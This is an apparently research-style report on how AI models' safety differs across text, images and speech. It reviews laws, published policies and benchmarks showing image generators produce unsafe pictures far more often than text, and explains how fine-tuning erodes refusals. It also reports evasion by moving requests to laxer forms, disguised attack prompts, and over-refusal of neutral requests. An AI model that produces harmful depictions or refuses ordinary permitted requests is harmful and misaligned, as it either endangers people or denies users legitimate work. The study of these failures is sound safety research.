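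Users can also convert one form into another. If a model writes a script but won't read it aloud, the user can paste the script into a voice generator. The service behind the Biden call offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Software can also transcribe a recording or read the lettering in a picture, so banning typed slurs achieves little if the model will draw them on a sign.

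This argument is strong for words, which change little when converted to another format, and much weaker for scenes. To turn a sentence describing a politician in handcuffs into a convincing photograph, the user still needs an image generator that will produce it, and that second tool adds nearly everything that makes the picture harmful. A developer can therefore reasonably let its model write the sentence but not generate the picture.

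Where conversion is easy, separate rules have another cost, because users will move to the laxest form. Suppose that a user tries each form once and can convert whatever comes out. If p_f is the chance that form f delivers the content and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p_text)(1 − p_image)(1 − p_speech)

In an invented example, the success rates are 5% for text, 30% for images and 5% for speech. A user who tries all three succeeds 36.8% of the time if the attempts are independent. Blocking the content completely in text lowers that only to 33.5%, while reducing the image rate to 5% lowers it to 14.3%. In reality, a request that fails in one form is more likely to fail in the others, which lowers the user's overall chance, but never below the rate of the laxest form.

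A single strict rule for text, images and audio would prevent this, but if the picture rule for violence also applied to text, a model couldn't write a fistfight in a novel. Applying the looser text rule to pictures would let people get realistic images of real politicians committing assaults. The arguments better support a mix of shared and separate rules. Where the harm lies in the words or the procedure, as with slurs, threats and instructions for making weapons, the same rule should apply to all three forms. Extra rules make sense for realistic depictions of events and for the faces and voices of real people.

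### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have arrived at a similar mixture for different reasons. In the United States, *18 USC 1466A* prohibits obscene sexual depictions of minors and covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A written story is not a visual depiction, so it falls outside this section. Text and speech can still fall under obscenity law, because the same chapter has general sections on obscene matter and one on broadcasting obscene language.

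Even for pictures, the law may depend on whether a real child appears. Steven Anderegg, of Wisconsin, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of minors. In August 2026 the federal Seventh Circuit appeals court held that the government couldn't prosecute him for possessing them at home, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). It relied on two Supreme Court precedents, one on obscene material in the home and one on virtual images. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* notes that the decision concerns images that do not depict a particular child.

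The ruling gives developers no reason to relax their own rules. It concerned the possession charge, but Anderegg was also charged with producing and distributing the images. A company that generates pictures for customers is producing and delivering them, and the privacy of the home is irrelevant to that.

British law is also stricter about pictures than text when the concern is what they depict, but it restricts text that gives instructions for abuse. In England and Wales, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 prohibits possessing certain sexual images of children, including drawings, but not written stories. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 covers things to read, look at or listen to, but it targets publication rather than private possession. The Serious Crime Act 2015 made it an offense to possess advice or guidance on how to sexually abuse children, which will usually be text.

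Some laws on faces and voices name the media they cover. In 2024, Tennessee added voices to a law that already protected people's names, photographs and likenesses. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Clark and Lewandowsky, requires disclosure when someone uses AI to make a deepfake in "image, audio or video content". That passage doesn't cover forged written statements, although Groh and colleagues found that people were worst at recognizing fabricated speeches when reading transcripts.

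### Published policies

Developers' public rules mostly restrict content, and only a few depend on its form. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* prohibit outputs that "describe or depict" gratuitous violence or explicit sexual acts. The rules on self-harm, drugs and weapons cover instructions and guides, which in practice are mostly text. Educational, documentary, artistic or scientific context can change whether an output is allowed, whatever its form.

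Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits "using personal data or biometrics without legally-required consent", which seems to cover a cloned voice. Google's policy for the Play app store applies to both text chatbots and image generators, and separately lists apps that make voice or video recordings of real people.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Its strictest category, prohibited content, contained only sexual content involving minors, which the model was not allowed to produce even by transforming material the user supplied. The model could transform hazardous information and sensitive personal data that the user supplied, but could not provide either itself. These categories don't mention a medium. The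 exception for transformations resembles the conversion argument, since a user who already has the text gains little from a translation. If reading a text aloud counts as a transformation, the exception fits speech less well, because a voice can impersonate someone even when the text doesn't. OpenAI's opt-out list for public figures, by contrast, applied only to pictures.

Midjourney, known for generating images, has a blunter rule. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, quotes it as "Do not generate images for political campaigns". A general-purpose assistant that applied the same rule to text would have to refuse to help a candidate draft a leaflet.

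Speech gets the least attention in these documents. Google's guidelines for Gemini never mention it, and the phrase "describe or depict" doesn't settle whether a model may read a harmless sentence in a menacing tone or in a voice like a celebrity's.

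## Unsafe pictures from models that refuse in words

Most published rules cover both text and pictures, but models don't follow them equally well in both. Lee and colleagues sent harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. It produced unsafe text for 6.2% of written requests for text and unsafe pictures for 26.4% of written requests for pictures. Google's models show a similar gap. Results for open models are more mixed, and several produce unsafe text more often than unsafe pictures.

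### The gap across models

UniSAFE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, has 6,802 requests across seven tasks. In four tasks the model produces a picture, by drawing one from a written prompt, editing one, combining two, or building one up over several turns. In the other three it produces text. The team started each request from a "trigger", the single element that makes it break the rules, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro work that into an otherwise innocent scene. They avoided blatant requests because a crude filter would block them and the results would show little about the model. When the user supplies a picture, the picture and the instruction each look harmless on their own.

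Three judge models, from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, labelled every result, and the unsafe rate is the average of their verdicts. Every category of harm has equal weight, however many requests it contains. These are the unsafe rates for the two commercial models and three of the open ones:

| Model | Picture from text | Edited picture | Two pictures combined | Picture over several turns | Text from text | Text from picture and text |
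|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 36.0% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% | 54.5% | 42.0% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | – | – | – | 50.3% | 36.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% | 34.6% |

Lee and colleagues say in their discussion that GPT-5's rate for text is below 5%, but their table lists rates of 5.5% to 12.7% for the three text tasks.

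The picture and text requests are not matched, though, and the Gemini row combines an image model with a separate text model. For Gemini, the difference between 44.0% and 36.4% is small enough that either problem could explain it. GPT-5's rate for pictures is about four times its rate for text, and unmatched requests would produce that gap only if the two sets were very different. But a separate image model may have drawn GPT-5's pictures too, as now seems to happen in ChatGPT.

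The four picture tasks do share their targets, so the differences between them are more reliable. GPT-5 was least safe when it combined two pictures, and Gemini when it built up a picture over several turns. OmniGen2's rate of unsafe pictures instead fell from 55.8% for a plain prompt to 17.4% over several turns, probably because it couldn't carry out the later edits. It is unlikely to have become more careful, since the open models in this test generated something whether or not the request was safe.

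Of the 15 models, 12 have results for both pictures and text. Eleven of these produced unsafe pictures from prompts more often than unsafe text. The exception is Nexus-GEN, at 42.6% for pictures and 43.1% for text. The pattern is weaker across all seven tasks. When each model's picture tasks and text tasks are averaged separately, Nexus-GEN, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1 are safer with pictures than with text. All three have low unsafe rates for combining pictures, the task at which weak models fail most easily.

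Safety also varies with the kind of content. Lee and colleagues found GPT-5, Gemini and OmniGen2 relatively robust against sexual and disturbing content, but weak against violence in pictures and against illicit or dangerous content in both pictures and text.

A comparison of newer models points the same way, although it also relies on separate models for text and pictures. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, tested five models on text and two on pictures, and two of the developers appear on both sides:

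| Developer | Text model | Safe results, text | Image model | Safe results, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | Nano Banana Pro | 52% |
| ByteDance | Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | Seedream 4.5 | 40% |

The same report's summary gives higher figures for the pictures, 60.00% and 47.94%, without explaining the difference. Even by those figures, both developers' image models were much less safe than their text models.

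It is unclear how much of this is due to the output form, because almost everything else differs too. The text score averages five sets of questions, including one in Chinese and a multiple-choice test of social bias. The picture score comes from 315 openly toxic prompts and a different judge model. When Ma and colleagues switched to prompts designed to get around safety measures, the order reversed for Google, with 54.00% of Nano Banana Pro's results safe against 41.17% of Gemini 3 Pro's. This shows that the prompts can matter as much as the output form, but not that Google's pictures are safer under attack, because the attacks on text and on pictures used different methods.

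### The gap within one model

Peng and colleagues provide the clearest contrast by testing text and pictures from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Their benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks: writing text, drawing a picture, editing a picture, and answering four kinds of question about a picture. The harm in these questions may lie in the picture, the words, both, or only their combination.

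The judge model judges each result twice. It first labels the result as unsafe, safe or a refusal, using a short summary of what the user was trying to achieve. It then judges the result without knowing the request. The two decisions can differ. For example, an instruction to disconnect a red wire sounds harmless if the judge doesn't know that the wire belongs to high-voltage equipment. A close-up of a bleeding wound may break the rules even if the request was innocent.

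For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the results were:

| Task | Requests | Refused | Unsafe, given the user's aim | Unsafe, judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | 630 | 67.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Draw a picture | 390 | 22.3% | 19.5% | 26.9% |
| Edit a picture | 229 | 35.8% | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| Answer questions about a picture (range over four tasks) | 1,690 | 13.1–64.5% | 2.2–8.0% | 1.1–7.7% |

The model produced about 5 unsafe texts from 630 requests, 76 unsafe pictures from 390 and 104 unsafe edits from 229. The edits are best compared with the questions about pictures, because in both cases the user supplies a picture and some text. The model's output was unsafe for 45.4% of the edits and at most 8.0% of the questions, so a picture in the input can't explain the gap by itself.

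Refusals don't fully explain the difference either. Gemini refused a larger share of edit requests than of drawing requests, but responded unsafely to edit requests more than twice as often. The difference lies in the requests it accepted, where only about 2% of the texts were unsafe, compared with 25% of the drawings and 71% of the edits. When Gemini didn't refuse to write, it nearly always wrote something harmless instead. A harmless alternative is harder to produce for an edit, because the harmful change is often the whole request and leaving it out would mean returning the original picture.

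These requests are still not matched. Peng and colleagues extended the text requests from AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful instructions from 2023, so developers have had years to train against similar prompts. They took the drawing requests from another existing benchmark and wrote the editing requests themselves. Training on prompts like the text requests may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of a difference between 1% and 45%.

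The size of the gap also depends on what the judge is asked. When the judge isn't told the user's aim, the rate of unsafe edits falls from 45.4% to 20.5%, because many edits are small and look harmless without that context. The rate for drawings rises from 19.5% to 26.9%, evidently because some drawings broke the rules without serving the harmful purpose in the request. Under either measure, both kinds of picture were unsafe at least 19 times as often as text.

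None of the eight open models that could draw refused any of the 390 drawing requests. Depending on the model, between 15.1% and 22.1% of the requests led to pictures that were unsafe given the user's aim. Gemini's 19.5% falls within that range, even though it refused more than a fifth of the requests. Show-o2 is the clearest case of an open model that refuses in words but draws. It refused 51.9% of the text requests and gave unsafe responses to 9.7%, while it refused no drawing requests and produced unsafe pictures for 20.8%.

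But six of the eight models were unsafe more often in text than in pictures. Emu3 produced unsafe text for 80.8% of requests and unsafe pictures for only 15.4%. These models have lost, or never had, much of the safety that Gemini shows in text, so they give few text refusals that an unsafe picture could contradict. For BAGEL, the two benchmarks give different results on whether text or pictures are less safe.

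The open models probably also produce fewer unsafe pictures because they are unable to draw some of what is requested. BAGEL's drawings were safe for 82.2% of the requests about private information but only 30.0% of those about physical and mental harm. Peng and colleagues suggest that BAGEL may be unable to draw recognizable individuals.

### When better understanding makes pictures less safe

If weak models look safe because they fail, models that understand prompts better should produce more unsafe pictures. Leng, Chu and colleagues tested this in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) by comparing two pure diffusion models, both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with five unified models. They had each model draw ten pictures for each of 1,184 prompts, 82,880 in all, and turned off the external safety filters to measure the models themselves. Each prompt's unsafe score was the share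 of its ten pictures that an OpenAI classifier flagged.

The unified models generally scored higher than the two diffusion models. The difference was especially clear for a set of long, detailed prompts, where the diffusion models averaged 0.280 and 0.200 and the unified models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus-Pro. This set has only 30 prompts, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

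Leng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how well the models understand prompts. The diffusion models often responded to complicated prompts with garbled shapes or a picture of the prompt's own words, and the classifier labeled nearly all of these pictures safe. To test this explanation, the team wrote a harmless version of each of 50 prompts with complicated language, which were originally posts on the message board 4chan.

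| Model | Damaged pictures, harmless versions | Damaged pictures, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| BAGEL | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 0% | 0% |
| VILA-U | 0% | 0% |

The diffusion models failed about as often on the harmless versions, so the failures were not refusals. A translation test supports this. When the team translated the long prompts into Chinese, the unsafe scores of both diffusion models fell to zero because the models couldn't follow the instructions, while VILA-U still scored 0.243.

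A rough calculation suggests that comprehension may explain most of the gap between BAGEL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but not the gap between BAGEL and the Turbo version. In a second test, with a filter added, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.027 on the full set of 4chan prompts and BAGEL scored 0.144. If only 20% of the diffusion model's pictures were intact, about 0.135 of the intact ones were unsafe, almost the same as BAGEL's rate. The same calculation for the Turbo version gives only 0.041. The 50 prompts were unusually complicated, so the share of damaged pictures in the full set was probably lower and the corrections should be smaller.

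Unified models and diffusion models also differ less clearly than the main results suggest. FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion model that Leng and colleagues tested separately, scored 0.350 on the long prompts, within the range of the unified models. With a different classifier, Janus scored 0.313 on those prompts, below both versions of Stable Diffusion. Whether a model understands the prompt probably matters more than whether it is unified.

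Google's image generators also seem to have become much better at carrying out harmful requests while refusing about as few of them. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 image generators 669 requests for pictures that would help someone do harm. The generators included Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nicknamed Nano Banana), which refused 2.69% of the requests, and its successor Nano Banana Pro, which refused 2.54%. Three judge models scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it carried out the harmful purpose. The share of pictures with an average above 4 rose from 24.8% for the older model to 85.6% for the newer one.

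### Which pictures newer generators refuse

Most requests in *FVH-Bench* are for pictures that don't look shocking, such as diagrams, screenshots and official records. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives dangerous advice about medication. The 11 generators refused an average of 2.45% of these requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but 94.6% of the pictures it made scored above 4 for how well they carried out the harmful purpose.

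Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 22.3% of the drawing requests from Peng and colleagues but only 2.69% of these requests. The settings may have differed, but the most likely reason is that its safeguards respond to what a picture shows rather than what it is for. Existing detectors have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues tested five on 500 of the harmful pictures, and the best recognized 44.0% when given only the picture.

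Human raters in this study also judged that the pictures supported the harmful purposes more than text versions of the same content did. If they are right, pictures of this kind would be more dangerous than text even if models refused both equally often. The study didn't test whether any model would produce the same content as text, so it doesn't measure a gap between a model's text and image outputs.

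Image generators are stricter about some subjects than others. In tests by Ma and colleagues, generators refused up to 52% of sexual prompts, while violent prompts led to unsafe pictures in up to 69% of cases or slightly more. Under attack, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 both often drew fights but usually left out blood and open wounds. Nano Banana Pro tended to draw a softened version of the request, whereas Seedream 4.5 relied more on refusing and often drew something clearly harmful when it didn't refuse.

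Open generators with little protection of either kind often produce unsafe pictures. *InGuard* (2026) reports that a judge model flagged pictures from five recent ones for about 72% to 91% of gory prompts and 31% to 77% of pornographic prompts. The judge flagged fewer than 4% of the pictures from harmless prompts, so overcaution is unlikely to be the main reason for the high rates.

Developers' models differ most when asked to put writing inside pictures. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested plain requests to draw a sign with a hateful statement on it, using 100 statements. GPT Image 2 returned a picture for 6% of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image for 19%, Ideogram 4.5 for 53% and Seedream 5.0 Pro for 97%. GPT Image 2 was far less strict with the hateful animal characters in *AnimalFarm*, which it drew for 66.6% of text-only requests. A text classifier can easily recognize a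 hateful sentence in a prompt, but a prompt for a hateful caricature may contain no offensive words, so the hate may be visible only in the finished picture.

OpenAI's own figure for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 1.09% unsafe, looks much better than most of these, but both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI tested a newer model with the full set of filters running and measured it against its own policy. *FVH-Bench* counts fake records and misleading diagrams as unsafe, but OpenAI's test may have contained few requests for them.

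A high refusal rate for pictures doesn't necessarily mean the policy is strict either. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, and for 44.0% of those about race. Some of the rejected prompts were neutral, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of requests. In *FVH-Bench*, where every request was meant to cause harm, Nano Banana 2 refused 2.99%. The model seems to be more cautious about mentions of an ethnic group than about forged documents.

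## Whether learning to draw weakens refusals in text

Six of the eight open models that Peng and colleagues asked to draw were unsafe more often in text than in pictures. One possible reason is that these models were built from language models that refused harmful requests, and that learning to draw weakened those refusals. There is good evidence that refusals weakened in some of these models, but it is much less clear that learning to draw was the cause.

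### Unified models and their backbones

Peng and colleagues also gave the 630 harmful text requests from their benchmark to two of the backbones. Both are "Instruct" versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which have had safety training. A response counted as safe only if the judge model rated it safe both with and without the user's aim in its input.

| Model | Backbone | Safe responses | Change from backbone (points) |
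|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 98.1% | – |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% | −8.7 |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% | −32.1 |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | −46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | – | 96.5% | – |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.6% | −8.9 |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 79.7% | −16.8 |

All five unified models were less safe than their backbones, and the larger Tar model lost more safety than the smaller one. A general decline in ability doesn't explain the pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the larger backbone scored 74.1%, BAGEL 66.7% and Show-o2 49.9%. BAGEL kept most of its knowledge but lost nearly half of its safe responses, while Show-o2 lost more knowledge but fewer safe responses.

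Peng and colleagues call this "unification-induced safety degradation". They say the phrase describes a process and that they haven't isolated a single cause. Turning a language model into a unified one changes its architecture, training data, training objective and parameters at once, and developers of open unified models generally don't repeat the safety training afterwards.

### The first token of the answer

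To see what had changed inside the models, Peng and colleagues looked at how each one begins its answer. For each of the 630 prompts, they recorded the probability each model gave to every possible first token, then calculated several quantities from these probabilities.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Refusal mass is the total probability of the tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". The refusal margin is positive when those tokens are more likely than the alternatives and negative when they are less likely.

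| | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.971 | 0.857 | 0.287 |
| Refusal mass | 0.942 | 0.173 | 0.0000178 |
| Refusal margin | +7.544 | −6.409 | −11.918 |

The backbone nearly always leans towards opening with a refusal, Tar-7B does so much less often, and BAGEL almost never does. Peng and colleagues suggest that unification may make a model's output more diverse and its refusals less precise. That fits BAGEL, whose entropy is about that of an even choice among 18 tokens (assuming natural logarithms). It fits Tar-7B less well, because that model's openings are still fairly predictable, though they tend not to be refusals.

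The first token also only loosely predicts whether the whole answer is a refusal or is safe. The backbone's refusal mass was 0.942, but the judge labelled only 27.3% of its responses as refusals and most of the others as harmless answers. Many of these harmless answers may have opened like a refusal and then steered the user elsewhere. BAGEL's refusal mass was close to zero, yet about half of its responses were safe. Show-o2 refused nearly twice as often as its backbone but was less safe.

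The experiment shows that the loss of refusals isn't only a problem with understanding images, because the prompts contained none. But it compares finished models, so it can't show which part of the training removed the refusals. The only hint that drawing interferes directly is that Tar sometimes produces image tokens in the middle of a text task. Peng and colleagues regard this as suggestive rather than a main explanation.

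### Comparisons with the wrong starting point

Peng and colleagues also cite Janus-Pro, which responded safely to 63.5% of the text requests, against 97.8% for DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a model that reads images but can't draw. Learning to draw may not explain this gap, because DeepSeek built Janus-Pro on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, a backbone without safety training, whereas DeepSeek-VL-Chat had safety training of its own.

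DeepSeek-VL-Base is a better comparison. It has the same backbone as Janus-Pro, no safety training and no ability to draw. It was safe on 64.8% of the requests, a difference from Janus-Pro of about eight responses out of 630. The two models refused almost equally often, at 40.3% and 39.8%. This pair gives no sign that drawing made text less safe. It doesn't quite rule that out, because DeepSeek-VL-Base scored 23.6% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and some of its safe responses may simply have been useless.

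A comparison between Show-o and its successor Show-o2 has a similar flaw. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the unsafe rate for text requests was 15.5% for Show-o and 54.1% for Show-o2. Both models can draw, so the ability to draw can't explain the difference. Show-o started from Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, and Show-o2 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues suspect that the choice of starting model is part of the reason. Show-o's limited ability to carry out requests probably matters too.

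BLIP3-o serves as a control in the same benchmark. Its developers froze the backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and trained only the diffusion network that generates the images. BLIP3-o's unsafe rate for text requests was 47.7%, compared with 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL itself, and the two models differed by about a point or less on the other two text tasks. This is expected, because both models generate text with the same parameters. A model can therefore learn to draw without losing text safety if the training leaves the backbone unchanged.

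The size of the loss also depends on the type of request. On the disguised requests that Lee and colleagues used, BAGEL's unsafe rate was only about 6 percentage points higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL, a close relative of its backbone. On the openly harmful requests that Peng and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-VL was safe 98.7% of the time and BAGEL only about half the time. BAGEL seems to have lost mainly the ability to refuse openly harmful requests, since Qwen models were already bad at catching disguised ones.

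### What the backbones went through

The comparison with Qwen2.5 is more valid for BAGEL, because BAGEL did start from a safety-trained model. The BAGEL paper gives the starting model only as "Qwen2.5", but the model card, ByteDance Seed's *BAGEL 7B MoT*, lists the Instruct version. The three larger unified models then received very different amounts of further training.

Show-o2 had the gentlest training. Xie, Yang and Shou (2025) first trained only the new parts for images, on about 66 million captioned pictures, and left the language model unchanged. They then trained the whole model on 9 million examples of understanding images and 16 million of generating them. They chose this order to preserve the model's knowledge of language without collecting a huge amount of text.

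Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as a Dialect*, trained Tar's entire language model in both stages, on a mixture of reading images, drawing and text-only tasks. BAGEL's training was the most extensive. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, report that, after a brief stage with the backbone frozen, they trained nearly all of the parameters on about 5.2 trillion tokens. Text-only data made up 5% of the samples.

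The order matches the losses, with Show-o2 losing least and BAGEL most. Three models with different designs can't establish a trend, but the pattern is consistent with refusals weakening as the amount of further training increases, whatever its content.

BAGEL's result is another reason to doubt that drawing is the main cause. BAGEL generates pictures with a separate set of parameters. Drawing can still affect the parameters that handle text, through the attention step, but less directly than in a model that uses one set for everything. If drawing were the main cause, BAGEL should have lost relatively little, but it lost the most.

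Deng and colleagues varied the share of image-generation data from 50% to 80% in a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. A larger share improved the pictures but had no consistent effect on text loss, which measures how badly the model predicts words. They didn't test refusals, which a model can lose while still predicting words well.

### Safety loss after ordinary fine-tuning

Language models can lose refusals without any training on images. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples can weaken its safety, even when the user doesn't intend this. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes the research that followed. In 2024, He and colleagues showed that the choice of examples matters, because fine-tuning degraded safety when they picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or in their effect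 on its parameters. By 2025, researchers had also found that bad behavior learned in one narrow task can spread to others, and that models can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data.

The effect also occurs in models that take in sound and have not been taught to draw. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models with four harmless datasets and found that the unsafe rate rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That worst case came from harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful content, so a random sample would probably do less damage.

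*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after such fine-tuning, a model refuses less, although a simple classifier can still tell from its internal activations whether a request is harmful. It would be worth checking whether this also holds for BAGEL. If it does, BAGEL's activations still distinguish the requests it should refuse, and the model has only stopped acting on that distinction.

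The closest test of drawing itself is by Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original parameters and trains small additions to them. In one run they taught it an anime style from 1,141 captioned pictures. The model's perplexity on ordinary English, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only from 13.71 to 13.78. Its scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and image understanding didn't change noticeably either.

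The same picture training was disastrous when it followed a round of training on text. Colasurdo and colleagues first taught the model Welsh and then the anime style:

| | English perplexity | Welsh perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Janus-Pro | 13.71 | 40.7 |
| After Welsh | 12.16 | 9.56 |
| After Welsh, then anime | 229.8 | 4,634 |
| The same, with text predictions held near the original model's | 13.53 | 168.8 |

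After the second round, the model continued an English sentence with only blank space, though it could still draw in the anime style. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced the damage to Welsh but didn't prevent it. Colasurdo and colleagues trace the problem to the objective used in the picture training, which didn't constrain the model's text even though text and pictures depend on the same parameters. In the last row, they added a penalty for drifting from the original model's text predictions. This protected English without making the pictures worse, but it couldn't protect Welsh, which the original model had never learned.

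So learning to draw in a new style can badly damage a model's text, but doesn't always. Refusals might be as fragile as the Welsh here, since both come from a later round of training on top of an existing model. This is a guess, because Colasurdo and colleagues didn't measure refusals. They also studied only one model, which had little safety training to lose. It could already draw, and learning to draw from scratch takes far more training than learning a new style.

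### An experiment that would isolate drawing

A better test would begin with several identical copies of one safety-trained backbone, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One copy would learn from text, from images to read and from pictures to draw. A control copy would get the same text and the same images to read, but with extra image-reading examples in place of the drawing ones, so that both copies receive equally many updates at the same learning rate. Neither would see any new refusals. If S₀ is the share of safe text responses from the untouched backbone, S_c the share from the control and S_d the share from the copy that learned to draw, then the total loss splits into two parts:

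S₀ − S_d = (S₀ − S_c) + (S_c − S_d)

The first part is the effect of further training in general, and the second is the effect of learning to draw. BAGEL's total loss was 46.7 points. Nobody yet knows how far a control trained like BAGEL but not taught to draw would fall. If it fell to 60% (an invented figure), ordinary training would account for 38.1 of the 46.7 points and learning to draw for 8.6.

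The experiment would need several random seeds and a mix of blatant, disguised and harmless requests. The harmless ones would help detect a copy that stays safe only by refusing everything. The experiment should test both shared parameters and separate sets like BAGEL's, since learning to draw may weaken refusals only when the parameters are shared. A third copy, trained without the drawing examples or the extra image-reading examples that replace them, would show whether the image-reading examples also weaken refusals.

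A partial version of this test might not require training new models, because Deng and colleagues have already trained small ones that differ only in their share of drawing data. If ByteDance kept them, someone could send them the 630 harmful requests and see whether the models trained on more drawing data refuse less often.

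## Where in the system a request is refused

In a commercial product, both the model and the software around it can stop a request. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he wants to frighten his neighbor, then asks for a photorealistic picture of a bloodstained knife on a doormat. The chat model may decline in words. If it doesn't, it may rewrite the request into something harmless, or a filter may block the prompt before the image generator starts. Software can also stop the generator partway through or block the finished picture. Each stage has different information, and not every model has all of these stages.

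### From the request to the finished picture

OpenAI described a chain of this kind in March 2025, when GPT-4o began generating images. First, the chat model could decline to call the image generator. If it called the generator, classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded images. After generation, more classifiers looked for child sexual abuse material, and a "reasoning monitor", a model trained to reason about the content policy, checked the image.

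OpenAI tested this system with the filters alone and again with the chat model's refusals added:

| Test set | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, chat refusals added | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, chat refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

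In the outside testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results by about a third but more than doubled over-refusal. One likely reason is that the chat model has to decide before the picture exists. A request for a battle scene could produce a bloodless painting or a photograph of corpses, and the system can find out which only by checking the finished picture. The harmless requests in the first two sets were probably close to breaking the rules, since over-refusal stayed below 1% for the realistic prompts. Those prompts came from across the safety categories, so the 6.8% figure doesn't measure how often everyday pictures break the rules.

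Some rules are easier to enforce at one stage than another. OpenAI's system refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, which is easy to enforce when the prompt names the artist and much harder from the picture alone. Other rules require checking the picture, because the prompt may not reveal that an uploaded photograph shows a child. OpenAI didn't allow edits of such photographs at launch and built a classifier to find them. The classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children in a test set, but about a fifth of the pictures it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

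OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) no longer lists the chat model's refusals as a separate layer. The remaining safeguards are much like the later ones for Images 2.5, with one check on the request and another on the pictures. In September 2026, OpenAI added a check for Images 2.5 that examines uploaded pictures together with the prompts for editing them. The chat model may still decline some requests, but these cards don't report how often.

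The Images 2.0 card does show what rewriting can achieve. In the product's "thinking" mode, a reasoning model works on the request before the picture is made, and OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones instead of refusing them. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in both modes and measured how many of the bad pictures each check would have caught:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
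|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the policy before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe pictures left, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode generated far fewer forbidden pictures than standard mode, but almost the same share would have reached the user. The filters caught a smaller part of what remained, presumably because the rewriting had already removed the obvious cases. In standard mode, the picture check caught 129 bad pictures that the prompt check missed, and the prompt check caught 60 that the picture check missed.

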